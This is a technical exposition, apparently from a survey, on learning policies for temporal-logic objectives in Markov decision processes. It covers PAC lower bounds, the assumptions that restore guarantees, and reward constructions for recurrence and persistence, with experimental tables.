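One can extend the argument from F *target* to another property by finding a word that satisfies the property but has no finite prefix that guarantees it. Such a word repeats a finite block for ever, and the same continuation would violate the property after any number of repetitions. For G ¬h, the word can be ∅ repeated for ever, and the continuation begins with {h}. For GF d, the word can be {d} repeated for ever, and the continuation is ∅ repeated for ever.

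The lower bound on N also holds for GF d if we relabel the two environments so that the lobby and the target have the label d and the pit has none. A run that ends in the target then has d at every step, and a run that ends in the pit has d only finitely often, so GF d holds exactly when the run reaches the target.

Such a word exists for every LTL property that is not a guarantee property. Yang and colleagues prove this using a deterministic Rabin automaton for the property. If no reachable accepting cycle had a path to a rejecting cycle, then entering an accepting cycle would settle that the property holds, and it would be a guarantee property. Otherwise, some reachable accepting cycle provides the repeated block, and a path from it to a rejecting cycle provides the continuation. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, every property that is not a safety property has a word that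 violates it, even though every finite prefix of that word can be extended to one that satisfies it. If neither argument applies to a property, it is both a safety and a guarantee property, so it has a fixed horizon.

For a property with horizon H, Yang and colleagues build a product with a finite automaton and give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. The agent then only has to maximise a sum of rewards over H steps, and a known algorithm does this with about

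|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here |S| counts product states, so it includes the automaton's size. A recent survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a rate of the same form as the first term, |S||A|H³/ε², as the best possible for finite-horizon problems. A designer who replaces "eventually" with a deadline thus gets a guarantee, but doubling the deadline multiplies this term by eight.

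The theorem still applies after an exact translation into rewards. A two-state reward machine realises F d at the word level, so its expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying F d. A PAC algorithm for undiscounted total reward would therefore also be a PAC algorithm for F d, and none exists. The same argument applies to the average-reward machines for obligation properties in the previous section.

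### How the barrier appears in experiments

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when the decisive transition is rarer. They combined each of five published ways of turning LTL formulas into rewards with Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA, for a total of 15 algorithms. They set ε to 0.1 and repeated each training run until they could estimate the probability of learning a near-optimal policy with a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

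One environment was the two-action construction, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 values of N from 10 to 100,000. The other was a grid with trapping cells, where the agent had to reach a goal and each move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. On the grid, N ranged from 3,540 to 90,000, or to 150,000 if an algorithm had not succeeded by then.

In every case, the probability of a near-optimal policy rose from about 0 to about 1 as N increased, but the rise came at a larger N when the useful transitions were less likely. For the first environment, the theoretical minimum number of samples for a 90% chance of success grows from 16 at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. An experimenter who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies or, therefore, when to stop.

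Both tasks were guarantee properties, so the experiments do not compare classes of the hierarchy. They also cannot prove that no better algorithm exists; the theorem does that. But they show that the dependence on p affects common algorithms even at ordinary probabilities such as one in ten.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The construction requires arbitrarily small p, so a known lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities rules it out. If every possible transition has probability at least p_min, an agent that tries an action n times misses a given possible outcome with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, 459 tries bring this below 1%. The agent can therefore learn with high confidence which transitions are possible, find the end components, and estimate the remaining probabilities well enough to plan.

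*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) follows this plan for all LTL formulas. Its algorithm uses p_min to learn the graph of possible transitions, then computes the maximal end components of the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton. It bounds the regret, the accumulated shortfall from the best satisfaction probability. Palasamudram and colleagues object that a learner with such a guarantee may still produce non-optimal policies infinitely often.

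Other assumptions limit how long the agent must wait before a finite run shows its long-run behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the "ε-recurrence time", roughly the time after which finite runs match the recurring behaviour of infinite runs with high probability. Given a bound T on this time, the number of samples its algorithm needs is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Jothimurugan and colleagues also list knowledge of the transition graph and probabilistic bounds on the length of runs as assumptions.

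These results are compatible with the theorem because the sample size depends on a quantity that describes the environment. The designer of a simulator or board game may know such a quantity. For a physical robot, the value used for p_min is often a guess, and the guarantee fails if the true minimum is smaller.

### Does recurrence cost more than reachability?

PAC learnability without assumptions does not distinguish F d from GF d, since both fail. With assumptions, Wagner and colleagues find a difference. They use two parameters:

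- B is an upper bound on the transient time, the expected number of steps before a run enters the states that it will keep revisiting. It must hold for every starting state and every policy that always takes the same action in the same state.
- p is a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition inside a maximal end component.

Reachability requires about B/ε² samples for each state-action pair, and recurrence requires about 1/p + B/ε². Both figures omit logarithmic factors, and matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can do substantially better. In the four-room building, the ramp makes the transient time B ten steps, and every transition inside a component has probability 1, so p = 1. With ε = 0.05, the formula for recurrence gives 1 + 4,000 before constants and logarithms, so recurrence needs almost no extra samples there. If some transition inside a component had probability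 10⁻⁶, the first term would rise to a million and far exceed the second.

The extra term arises because the learner has to find the end components. Suppose the robot can go to an east wing, where it ends up at a depot for ever with probability 1/2, or to a west wing. In the west wing, each step in a corridor leads to a depot with probability β, and from there the robot returns to the corridor. If β = 0, going east is best and satisfies GF d with probability 1/2. If β is positive, going west satisfies GF d with probability 1. A learner that must come within 1/4 of the best probability therefore has to find out whether β is 0, which takes about 1/β samples when β is small.

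The transient time in this example, whose structure follows theirs, is at most two steps for every β, because the robot is already among the states it will keep revisiting. A bound on B alone therefore doesn't help. For F d, the corridor would be transient, because one arrival at the depot completes the task. The robot waits there for about 1/β steps, so a bound on B limits how small β can be.

The 1/p term does not grow as ε shrinks, because the learner has to see each transition inside a component only once, to know that it exists, and does not have to measure its probability. According to Wagner and colleagues, an earlier bound for the same kind of sampling was 1/p_min + |S|²B/ε⁴ per pair. At ε = 0.05, replacing 1/ε⁴ with 1/ε² reduces that factor from 160,000 to 400.

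Their algorithm also handles a second requirement, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often with probability at least q. A policy that always takes the same action in the same room may fail, for example when the depot and the charger lie on opposite sides of one room. A policy that chooses between them at random each time it enters the room visits both infinitely often. In general, an optimal policy can pick one of two such randomised policies at the start and follow it for the whole run.

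### Learning without a deadline

A learning algorithm can also work without a known p_min, but then there is no way to tell when it has finished. In stage k, the algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ and aims for ε = δ = 2⁻ᵏ. Once 2⁻ᵏ is no larger than p_min, the assumption is correct and each stage has a PAC guarantee.

The algorithm outputs only policies that always take the same action in the same state. Once ε is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities among these policies, any of them within ε of the best is optimal. The failure probabilities 2⁻ᵏ have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After some stage, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies.

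The agent cannot recognise that stage, because it depends on the unknown probabilities. The worst-case bound is also far from practical. If D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any state and action, the proven lower bound on the gap is

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

For four states, two actions and probabilities in whole percentages, this is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which ε would pass only at stage 131.

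In tests on nine standard verification benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policy's success probability settled much earlier, at a median of stage 2. On the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the upper and lower bounds on the best value began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had found a good policy long before it could certify one. However, some benchmarks are easy. In Zeroconf, for example, the best possible probability is 0, so every policy is optimal. The implementation also differs from the analysed algorithm to save time.

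Bounds of this kind offer another way to weaken the guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger that runs for a given time and returns a policy together with the ε it has achieved. To be safe, such a method underestimates every transition probability. With 1,000 samples of an action and an error probability of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a reduction of about 0.05 in each estimated probability. The missing probability counts as failure in the lower bound on the policy's value and as success in the upper bound. In the two-environment construction, a learner that has never left the lobby can report only that the value lies between 0 and 1, which is true of any policy.

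### Changing the objective to a continuous one

In their later paper on continuous objectives, Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if one counts only samples. If the objective is also computable, the learner needs only a bounded amount of computation. Here, an objective is computable if a program can approximate a word's value to any accuracy after reading a finite prefix. The truth value of F d is not computable in this sense, because after a prefix without a depot visit it could still be 0 or 1.

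The proof cuts the objective off at a finite horizon. By continuity, there is an H such that the first H steps of a word determine its value to within ε/2. The learner extends each prefix of length H arbitrarily to an infinite word, uses that word's value as a single reward at step H, and applies a finite-horizon PAC algorithm.

This general construction treats each history as a separate state. Four states and two actions already give more than a billion histories of length ten, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but not that it is efficient. For this result, Yang and colleagues drop the requirement that N be polynomial. For a discounted reward machine, the ordinary product gives a much smaller state space.

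Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. One counterexample is the objective that assigns 0 to the single word abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other word. It is not continuous, but a finite MDP under a memoryless policy produces that word with probability 0. Every memoryless policy is therefore optimal, so a learner can return any of them without sampling.

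The theorem covers discounted reward machines, variants of LTL with discounting or randomly expiring operators, and published reward schemes that approach an LTL objective as a parameter tends to a limit. For any fixed parameter, a learner can find a near-optimal policy for the substitute objective, but that policy may be useless for the original property. In the two-environment construction with p = 10⁻⁶, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the target, the right action has an expected return of about 0.0001. The wrong action has a return of 0, which is within ε = 0.01 of optimal, so a PAC algorithm may return a policy that never reaches the target.

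## How can rewards be built for recurrence, persistence and reactivity?

No total of rewards matches the truth value of GF d or FG d on every word. Under average reward, no finite machine that reads only labels gives optimal policies for them in every environment. Some of the constructions below therefore have a parameter that must be close enough to a limit, some depend on details of the environment, and one changes what the formula means.

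### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

An early attempt came from Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They build rewards from the pairs (B, G) of a Rabin automaton, each of which requires a run to visit G infinitely often and B only finitely often:

1. Form the product of the MDP and a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula.
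2. For each pair, define a separate reward function that is positive in G, negative in B and 0 elsewhere.
3. For each pair, learn a policy that maximises the discounted return.
4. Check whether any of these policies satisfies the formula with probability 1, which requires only the strongly connected components of the resulting Markov chain.

A discount factor γ close to 1 is meant to make the agent keep returning to G, and a large penalty to make it stop visiting B. Sadigh and colleagues state a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, a large enough γ and a large enough penalty lead to such a policy. For formulas that no policy can satisfy with probability 1, they offer only case studies of a grid world and a traffic network.

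The theorem is false. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give two counterexamples. The first has four places, here a hall, an east room, a west room and a hazard. From the hall, the action "go" leads to the east or the west room with probability 1/2 each. From either room, "go" leads back to the hall or into the hazard with probability 1/2 each. The robot can also rest wherever it is. The property is

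(FG *east* ∨ FG *west*) ∧ G ¬h.

A robot that goes once and then rests forever satisfies the property with certainty. But the automaton has one pair for each room, and the designer must choose one before learning starts. With the pair for the east room, every state outside that room is in B, so a robot that rests in the west room receives the penalty at every step. Moving on cannot be worse and may lead to the east room, so the optimal robot moves on, whatever the penalty and the discount factor. Its probability x of ending up in the east room satisfies x = 1/2 + x/4, so x = 2/3. The pair for the west room gives the same result. If "go" has unequal probabilities p and 1 − p, the success probabilities for the two pairs are 1/(2 − p) and 1/(1 + p), both below 1.

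The second counterexample needs only one pair, with an empty B. The agent accepts a risk of failure in return for more frequent rewards, as the robot did when choosing between two wings in the section on discounted and average rewards.

The agent can choose a pair while acting rather than in advance. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) adds the index of the current pair to the product state, so the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of pairs. Reducing the condition to a single pair would probably require exponentially many states. The paper's method, too, needs a discount factor above some threshold.

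### Stopping at random

Hahn and colleagues replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the agent chooses when to commit. In the example with two rooms, the agent can wait until the robot has landed in one of them and then commit to that one. A Büchi condition also has no set B, so only good events need a reward. The construction has a parameter ζ between 0 and 1:

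1. Form the product of the MDP and the automaton, and add a new state t that the agent never leaves.
2. Redirect each accepting transition to t with probability 1 − ζ, and multiply the probabilities of its original outcomes by ζ.
3. Pay a reward of 1 on arrival at t and nothing anywhere else.

The agent then only has to maximise the probability of reaching t. The learning program does not need to build the new MDP. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) describes a version in which a program tosses a biased coin whenever the automaton makes an accepting transition. With probability 1 − ζ, the program gives the reward and ends the episode.

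Suppose a run would make k accepting transitions if nothing stopped it. The probability that the coin never stops it is ζᵏ, so the expected reward is 1 − ζᵏ. If k is infinite, the expected reward is 1, which is correct. If k is finite, the run fails and should earn 0, but its expected reward is still 1 − ζᵏ.

| Accepting transitions | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.999 | ζ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
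| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fixed ζ can therefore lead to the wrong policy. Suppose one wing of the building allows exactly ten depot visits before the depot closes, while another lets the robot visit a depot infinitely often with probability 0.09 and otherwise allows no visits. With ζ = 0.99, the first wing has value 0.096 and the second 0.09, so an optimal robot chooses the first, where it always violates GF d. With ζ = 0.999, the first wing's value falls to 0.010, and the robot correctly chooses the second.

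In any one finite MDP, a ζ close enough to 1 corrects all such errors. Let a be a policy's probability of making infinitely many accepting transitions, and let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in an end component. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ), the policy's expected reward lies between a and a + (1 − ζ)f. As in the argument about discount factors for F d, only finitely many policies matter. Let δ be the gap between the best value of a and the next best. If (1 − ζ)f is below δ for all of these policies, only a policy with the best value of a can have the highest expected reward. In the example with two wings, f is 10 and δ is 0.09, so any ζ above 0.991 works. In an unknown environment, the designer knows neither f nor δ.

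If some policy satisfies the property with probability 1, any ζ works in theory. Such a policy reaches t with probability 1, while a policy that might settle in a component without accepting transitions reaches t with a lower probability. But the difference can be too small to learn. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model in which the agent chooses between two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a failing component, and the other has none until it reaches an accepting component. With 20 accepting transitions on the failing chain and ζ = 0.5, for example, an agent that chose that chain would reach t with probability 0.999999, even though its probability of satisfying the property is 0.

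The experiment ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, five times for each value of ζ. When ζ was low, the learner rated both chains equally, and a policy that mixed them succeeded with probability 0.5. As ζ increased, the probability of success jumped to 1, and at ζ = 0.9999 the learner's estimate for the failing chain reached its true value of 0.

Ties also occur when ζ is high. Suppose a state has two actions that both return to it, and only the first makes an accepting transition. Both actions have value 1, because an agent that takes the second can still take the first later, but an agent that always takes the second never succeeds. The group's software, Mungojerrie, chooses at random among the actions with the highest value so that it takes the first one infinitely often.

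Q-learning found the correct maximum satisfaction probability in all 21 test models, which had up to 122 environment states. A model checker with full knowledge of each MDP confirmed the results. However, in 19 of the models the maximum was 1, and in that case any ζ is correct in theory, so the tests provide little evidence about how hard it is to choose ζ when even the best policy can fail.

The main practical drawback is delay. A robot that visits the depot every tenth step has to wait 1,000 steps on average for its reward when ζ = 0.99, and 10,000 when ζ = 0.999. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, point out that this requires long training episodes. Their alternative is equivalent to a "biased" discount, one that applies only at accepting transitions. If the agent receives 1 − ζ at each accepting transition and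 all later rewards are multiplied by ζ, then k of them add up to

(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − ζᵏ.

The score is the same as before, but the agent receives some of it at the first accepting transition instead of waiting for the coin.

In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening also attach rewards to the accepting condition of a limit-deterministic automaton. For finite MDPs, they prove that maximising expected reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. For continuous state spaces, they use neural networks and report experiments, but they don't prove the same result. This method also depends on a suitable discount factor, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* notes.

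### Adding an acceptance condition to the reward machine

The ζ construction treats all successful runs alike, but a designer may prefer some to others. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines a Büchi automaton with a reward machine. Each transition of the combined machine has a reward, and some transitions are also marked as accepting. The agent must first maximise the probability of making accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this, it should maximise the discounted return.

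In one example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a dangling wire blocks the path between two of them. The robot can take the long way round or try to fix the wire, but trying disables the robot with probability 1/5. If it gets a reward for every completed round, the robot tries to fix the wire because the shorter route brings later rewards sooner. If the transitions that complete a round are also accepting, the robot takes the long way because the risk of being disabled lowers the probability of patrolling forever.

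An optimal policy may not exist for this pair of goals. Suppose the robot must visit the depot infinitely often but earns 1 for every step it spends elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can stay away for 1,000 steps, earn 99.996, and then remain at the depot forever. It could always earn slightly more by staying away longer, but it can earn the full 100 only by never visiting the depot. Hahn and colleagues therefore look for policies that come within a chosen ε of the best return.

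To find them, they convert both goals into a single total reward, using two copies of the product. The agent starts in the first copy, where it receives the ordinary rewards without a discount. After each step, it moves to the second copy with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the intended discount factor. It is still in the first copy after n steps with probability λⁿ, so its expected total there equals the discounted return. In the second copy the ordinary rewards stop and the ζ construction applies, with a reward of F instead of 1 for reaching t. The total is therefore approximately

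discounted return + F × satisfaction probability.

F has to be large enough that no gain in return can outweigh a loss in satisfaction probability. If returns can differ by 100 and the two highest satisfaction probabilities differ by 0.2, F has to be roughly 500 or more. After training, the agent follows the first copy's policy until later rewards no longer matter, then switches to the second copy's policy.

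Hahn and colleagues applied tabular Q-learning to nine tasks whose products had 6 to 1,254 states. Learning took 0.3 to 165 seconds, and they checked the learned values against exact solutions. They adjusted the parameters to the task, with F between 10 and 500 and ζ between 0 and 0.99.

### Average reward with a machine that reads states

Le and colleagues' translation to average reward has no parameter that must approach a limit. It uses a reward machine because a memoryless reward cannot work even for "visit the petrol station exactly once" (see the first section). To build the simpler version of the machine, the designer must know which transitions are possible but need not know how likely they are.

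The obvious idea is to emit 1 whenever the product is in an accepting end component. This fails in the four-room building from the previous section. The corridor and the depot form an accepting end component for GF d, but a robot that rests in the corridor for ever would earn the maximum without visiting the depot. Le and colleagues therefore use accepting end components with exactly one action in each state. They show that every accepting end component contains one of these. The machine is built as follows:

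1. Form the product of the environment's transition graph and a deterministic Rabin automaton.
2. Choose single-action accepting components that together cover every state belonging to any such component.
3. For each covered state, prescribe the action from the first component on the list that contains it.
4. Emit 1 at every step in a covered state and 0 elsewhere. If the robot takes any other action in a covered state, move to a sink that emits 0 for ever.

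In the four-room building, the prescribed actions are "enter" in the corridor and "leave" at the depot. A robot that takes the ramp and then alternates between these actions earns an average of 1 with probability 0.9, so its expected average equals its satisfaction probability. A robot that rests once in the corridor and then alternates for ever also satisfies GF d, but its average is 0. The machine therefore scores some words wrongly, but it still gives optimal policies because an optimal robot has no reason to rest.

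The proof first shows that no policy's expected average exceeds its satisfaction probability. It then shows that for every policy there is another whose expected average is at least the original policy's satisfaction probability. The maximum expected average therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and every policy within ε of the best average is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. Policy-level realisation does not guarantee this in general.

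If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine must record the ones it sees. Its state consists of the Rabin automaton's state, the set of product transitions seen so far, and a flag. The machine chooses its components from the recorded transitions. If the robot deviates from a prescribed action, the flag turns the reward off, and a newly discovered transition turns the reward back on. The machine may reward a component with an exit it has not yet recorded, but a robot that stays in such a component keeps repeating the same actions, so with probability 1 it eventually discovers the exit.

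This machine works for every ω-regular property and all transition probabilities, but it is enormous. With four rooms, two actions and two automaton states, there are 64 possible product transitions, and so up to 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) sets of them. The machine also has to read the environment's states and actions, so the designer needs a new one for each building.

Le and colleagues also show how to learn a policy for average reward. In stage k, a PAC algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within an error of 1/k, and fails with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities add up to about 1.64, so on average fewer than two stages fail. With probability 1, every policy after some stage is optimal for average reward, and hence for the property. But as with other methods that learn only in the limit, the agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage.

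### Learning in a single run

Most of the methods above train in episodes, resetting the environment to its initial state after each one. But a robot in a real building may have to learn in one uninterrupted run. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses average reward for this setting, under two restrictions.

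The first is that the environment must be "communicating", meaning that from every state some policy can reach every other state. This excludes buildings with wings that the robot can never leave.

The second concerns the property, which must be an absolute liveness property. This means that at least one word satisfies it and adding any finite prefix to a satisfying word gives another satisfying word. F d, GF d, FG d and GF d ∧ FG ¬h all qualify, but G ¬h doesn't, because the added prefix could contain a hazard. A satisfiable LTL formula φ is an absolute liveness property exactly when it is equivalent to F φ. Putting F in front of any satisfiable formula therefore makes it suitable, but usually weakens it. For instance, G ¬h becomes FG ¬h, which allows any finite number of hazards.

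Even when the environment is communicating, its product with an automaton may not be. An automaton for "always at the depot from some point on, or never there from some point on" requires an irreversible choice between the two options, so an agent that chooses the wrong one cannot recover within the same run. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state without moving the robot. Each reset earns a negative reward c, each accepting transition earns 1, and every other transition earns 0.

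The penalty c has to be large enough that a policy that resets forever earns a lower average reward than one that stops resetting. If a policy resets on a fraction p of its steps, its average reward is at most pc + (1 − p). Let p_min be the smallest such fraction among the memoryless policies on the product that reset infinitely often. Any c below −1/p_min makes the average of all these policies negative, while a policy that stops resetting has an average of at least 0. With p_min = 0.01, c = −101 is enough. But p_min depends on the environment, so here too the designer has to guess a parameter.

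In a communicating environment, rewarding each accepting transition does not lead the robot to risk violating the property in order to make accepting transitions more often. The robot can always travel to a component with a higher average reward, so all the components in which an optimal robot might settle have the same average. If that average is positive, each of them contains an accepting transition, and the robot satisfies the property with probability 1. If the average is 0, no policy can satisfy the property.

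The guarantee covers only memoryless policies on the product. For FG d, a robot with memory could stay at the depot for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, then three, and so on, leaving and resetting after each stay. Its average reward tends to 1, the same as for a robot that stays forever, but it violates FG d.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the ζ construction and with a method by Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses a separate discount factor at accepting states. They chose ten benchmarks, drew 200 random parameter settings per method for each, and trained for 10 million steps without resetting the environment. On many benchmarks, neither older method succeeded with any setting. The new method reached a satisfaction probability of 1 with some settings on every benchmark.

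They then allowed the older methods to train in episodes and tuned all three by hand. The table shows average learning times in seconds over five runs.

| Benchmark | Product states | Average reward | ζ construction | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
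| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was fastest on three benchmarks and tied on one, but it was slower than both other methods on the two largest. Since it does not consistently learn faster, its advantage is that it does not need episodes.

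An extended version published in 2026, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, also covers environments with some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. This extension also requires the property to still hold after any finite prefix is removed. GF d and FG d still qualify, but F d does not, because the removed prefix could contain the only visit.

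The extended version adds a second goal, a high average of some other reward. Suppose the robot must visit the depot infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends elsewhere. It can achieve both goals perfectly by visiting ever more rarely, but this requires unlimited memory. With finite memory, it can only come close to an average of 1. The construction therefore interrupts the agent with a small probability β at each step, after which every step carries a penalty until the agent makes an accepting transition. In seven case studies, all learned policies satisfied the property with probability 1. Their average rewards were within about 0.004 of the best possible in six cases and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

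### Discounting the formula

One can also change the meaning of an LTL formula so that discounted rewards fit it. In discounted LTL, every temporal operator has its own discount factor λ below 1, and a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each word. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, "or" takes the maximum and "and" takes the minimum. If d first holds at step n, F d has the value λⁿ. If a hazard h first occurs at step n, G ¬h has the value 1 − λⁿ, and if no hazard ever occurs, its value is 1.

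Nested operators reward long stretches of good behaviour. For FG d, a stay at the depot that begins at step n and lasts m steps has value λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the discount factors for F and G. The value of the word is the highest value among its stays. If both factors are 0.99, a robot that spends the first 500 steps at the depot and then leaves for good scores 0.993. A robot that arrives at step 100 and stays for ever scores 0.366, although only the second robot satisfies the ordinary formula.

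Discounted GF d depends in the same way on the worst gap between visits. A robot that visits the depot at steps 9, 19, 29 and so on scores 0.914. If it stops visiting after step 999, its score does not change, because the discount makes the endless gap that follows count for less than the nine steps before the first visit. Discounted LTL therefore keeps the notation for recurrence and persistence but no longer distinguishes finitely many visits from infinitely many.

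In return, learning becomes easier. Alur and colleagues give a PAC algorithm for every discounted LTL formula, with no assumptions about the transition probabilities. If all operators in the formula have the same discount factor, there is a reward machine whose discounted return reproduces the formula's value, so an optimal policy needs only finite memory. If the discount factors differ, an optimal policy may need infinite memory, which rules out a finite reward machine in general. No one yet knows whether an optimal policy can be computed for such formulas when the MDP is known.

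Even with a single discount factor, the machine may have to count steps. The formula G *p* ∧ F ¬*p* is contradictory in ordinary LTL, but in discounted LTL its value is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ if *p* first fails at step k. An agent does best by letting *p* first fail when λᵏ is about 1/2, which is at step 69 for λ = 0.99 and at step 693 for λ = 0.999.

A reward machine for this formula with λ = 0.99 can count the first 69 steps. If *p* fails at step k within those 69, the machine emits λ⁻ᵏ − 1, which discounting turns into 1 − λᵏ. If *p* fails at a later step k, the machine emits 1, which discounting turns into λᵏ. The machine needs 71 states: 69 for counting, one for all later steps and one for "finished". If the two operators had different discount factors, this method of cancelling the discount would not apply directly.

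### Adding time bounds

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued quantities, such as speed or distance, and usually gives each temporal operator a time interval. If time advances in steps, a reward machine can treat a comparison such as "speed below 2" as a label and use its states to count steps. A formula whose intervals are all bounded is a fixed-horizon property.

An unbounded "always" around a bounded "eventually" gives a safety property. For example, a designer could replace GF d with "every ten consecutive steps include a depot visit". A machine with 11 states implements this at the word level. Ten states count the steps since the last visit, and entering the eleventh, which records failure, gives a reward of −1. The bound makes the requirement stricter, so a robot that visits the depot every twentieth step for ever satisfies GF d but fails the new property.

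### Comparing the constructions

| Construction | Properties covered | What the designer must know or choose | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin rewards (Sadigh and colleagues) | Intended for all of LTL | A discount factor and a penalty | None in general, because counterexamples refute the theorem |
| ζ construction (Hahn and colleagues) | All ω-regular properties | A ζ close enough to 1, which depends on the transition probabilities unless success with probability 1 is possible | Optimal policies maximise the satisfaction probability |
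| Omega-regular reward machines (Hahn and colleagues) | All ω-regular properties, with a discounted reward as second goal | A large enough F and a ζ close enough to 1 | Highest satisfaction probability, with a return within ε of the best |
| Average reward, possible transitions known (Le and colleagues) | All ω-regular properties | States, actions, labels and possible transitions | Optimal and near-optimal policies carry over |
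| Average reward, possible transitions unknown (Le and colleagues) | All ω-regular properties | States, actions and labels | The same, but the machine is exponentially large |
| Average reward with automaton resets (Kazemi and colleagues) | Absolute liveness properties in communicating MDPs | A large enough reset penalty, which depends on the MDP | Optimal memoryless policies on the product maximise the satisfaction probability |
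| Discounted LTL with one discount factor (Alur and colleagues) | All LTL formulas, with a changed meaning | The discount factor | Exact for the new meaning, and PAC-learnable |
| Time-bounded recurrence | Recurrence with a deadline, which is a safety property | The deadline | Word-level realisation of the stricter property |
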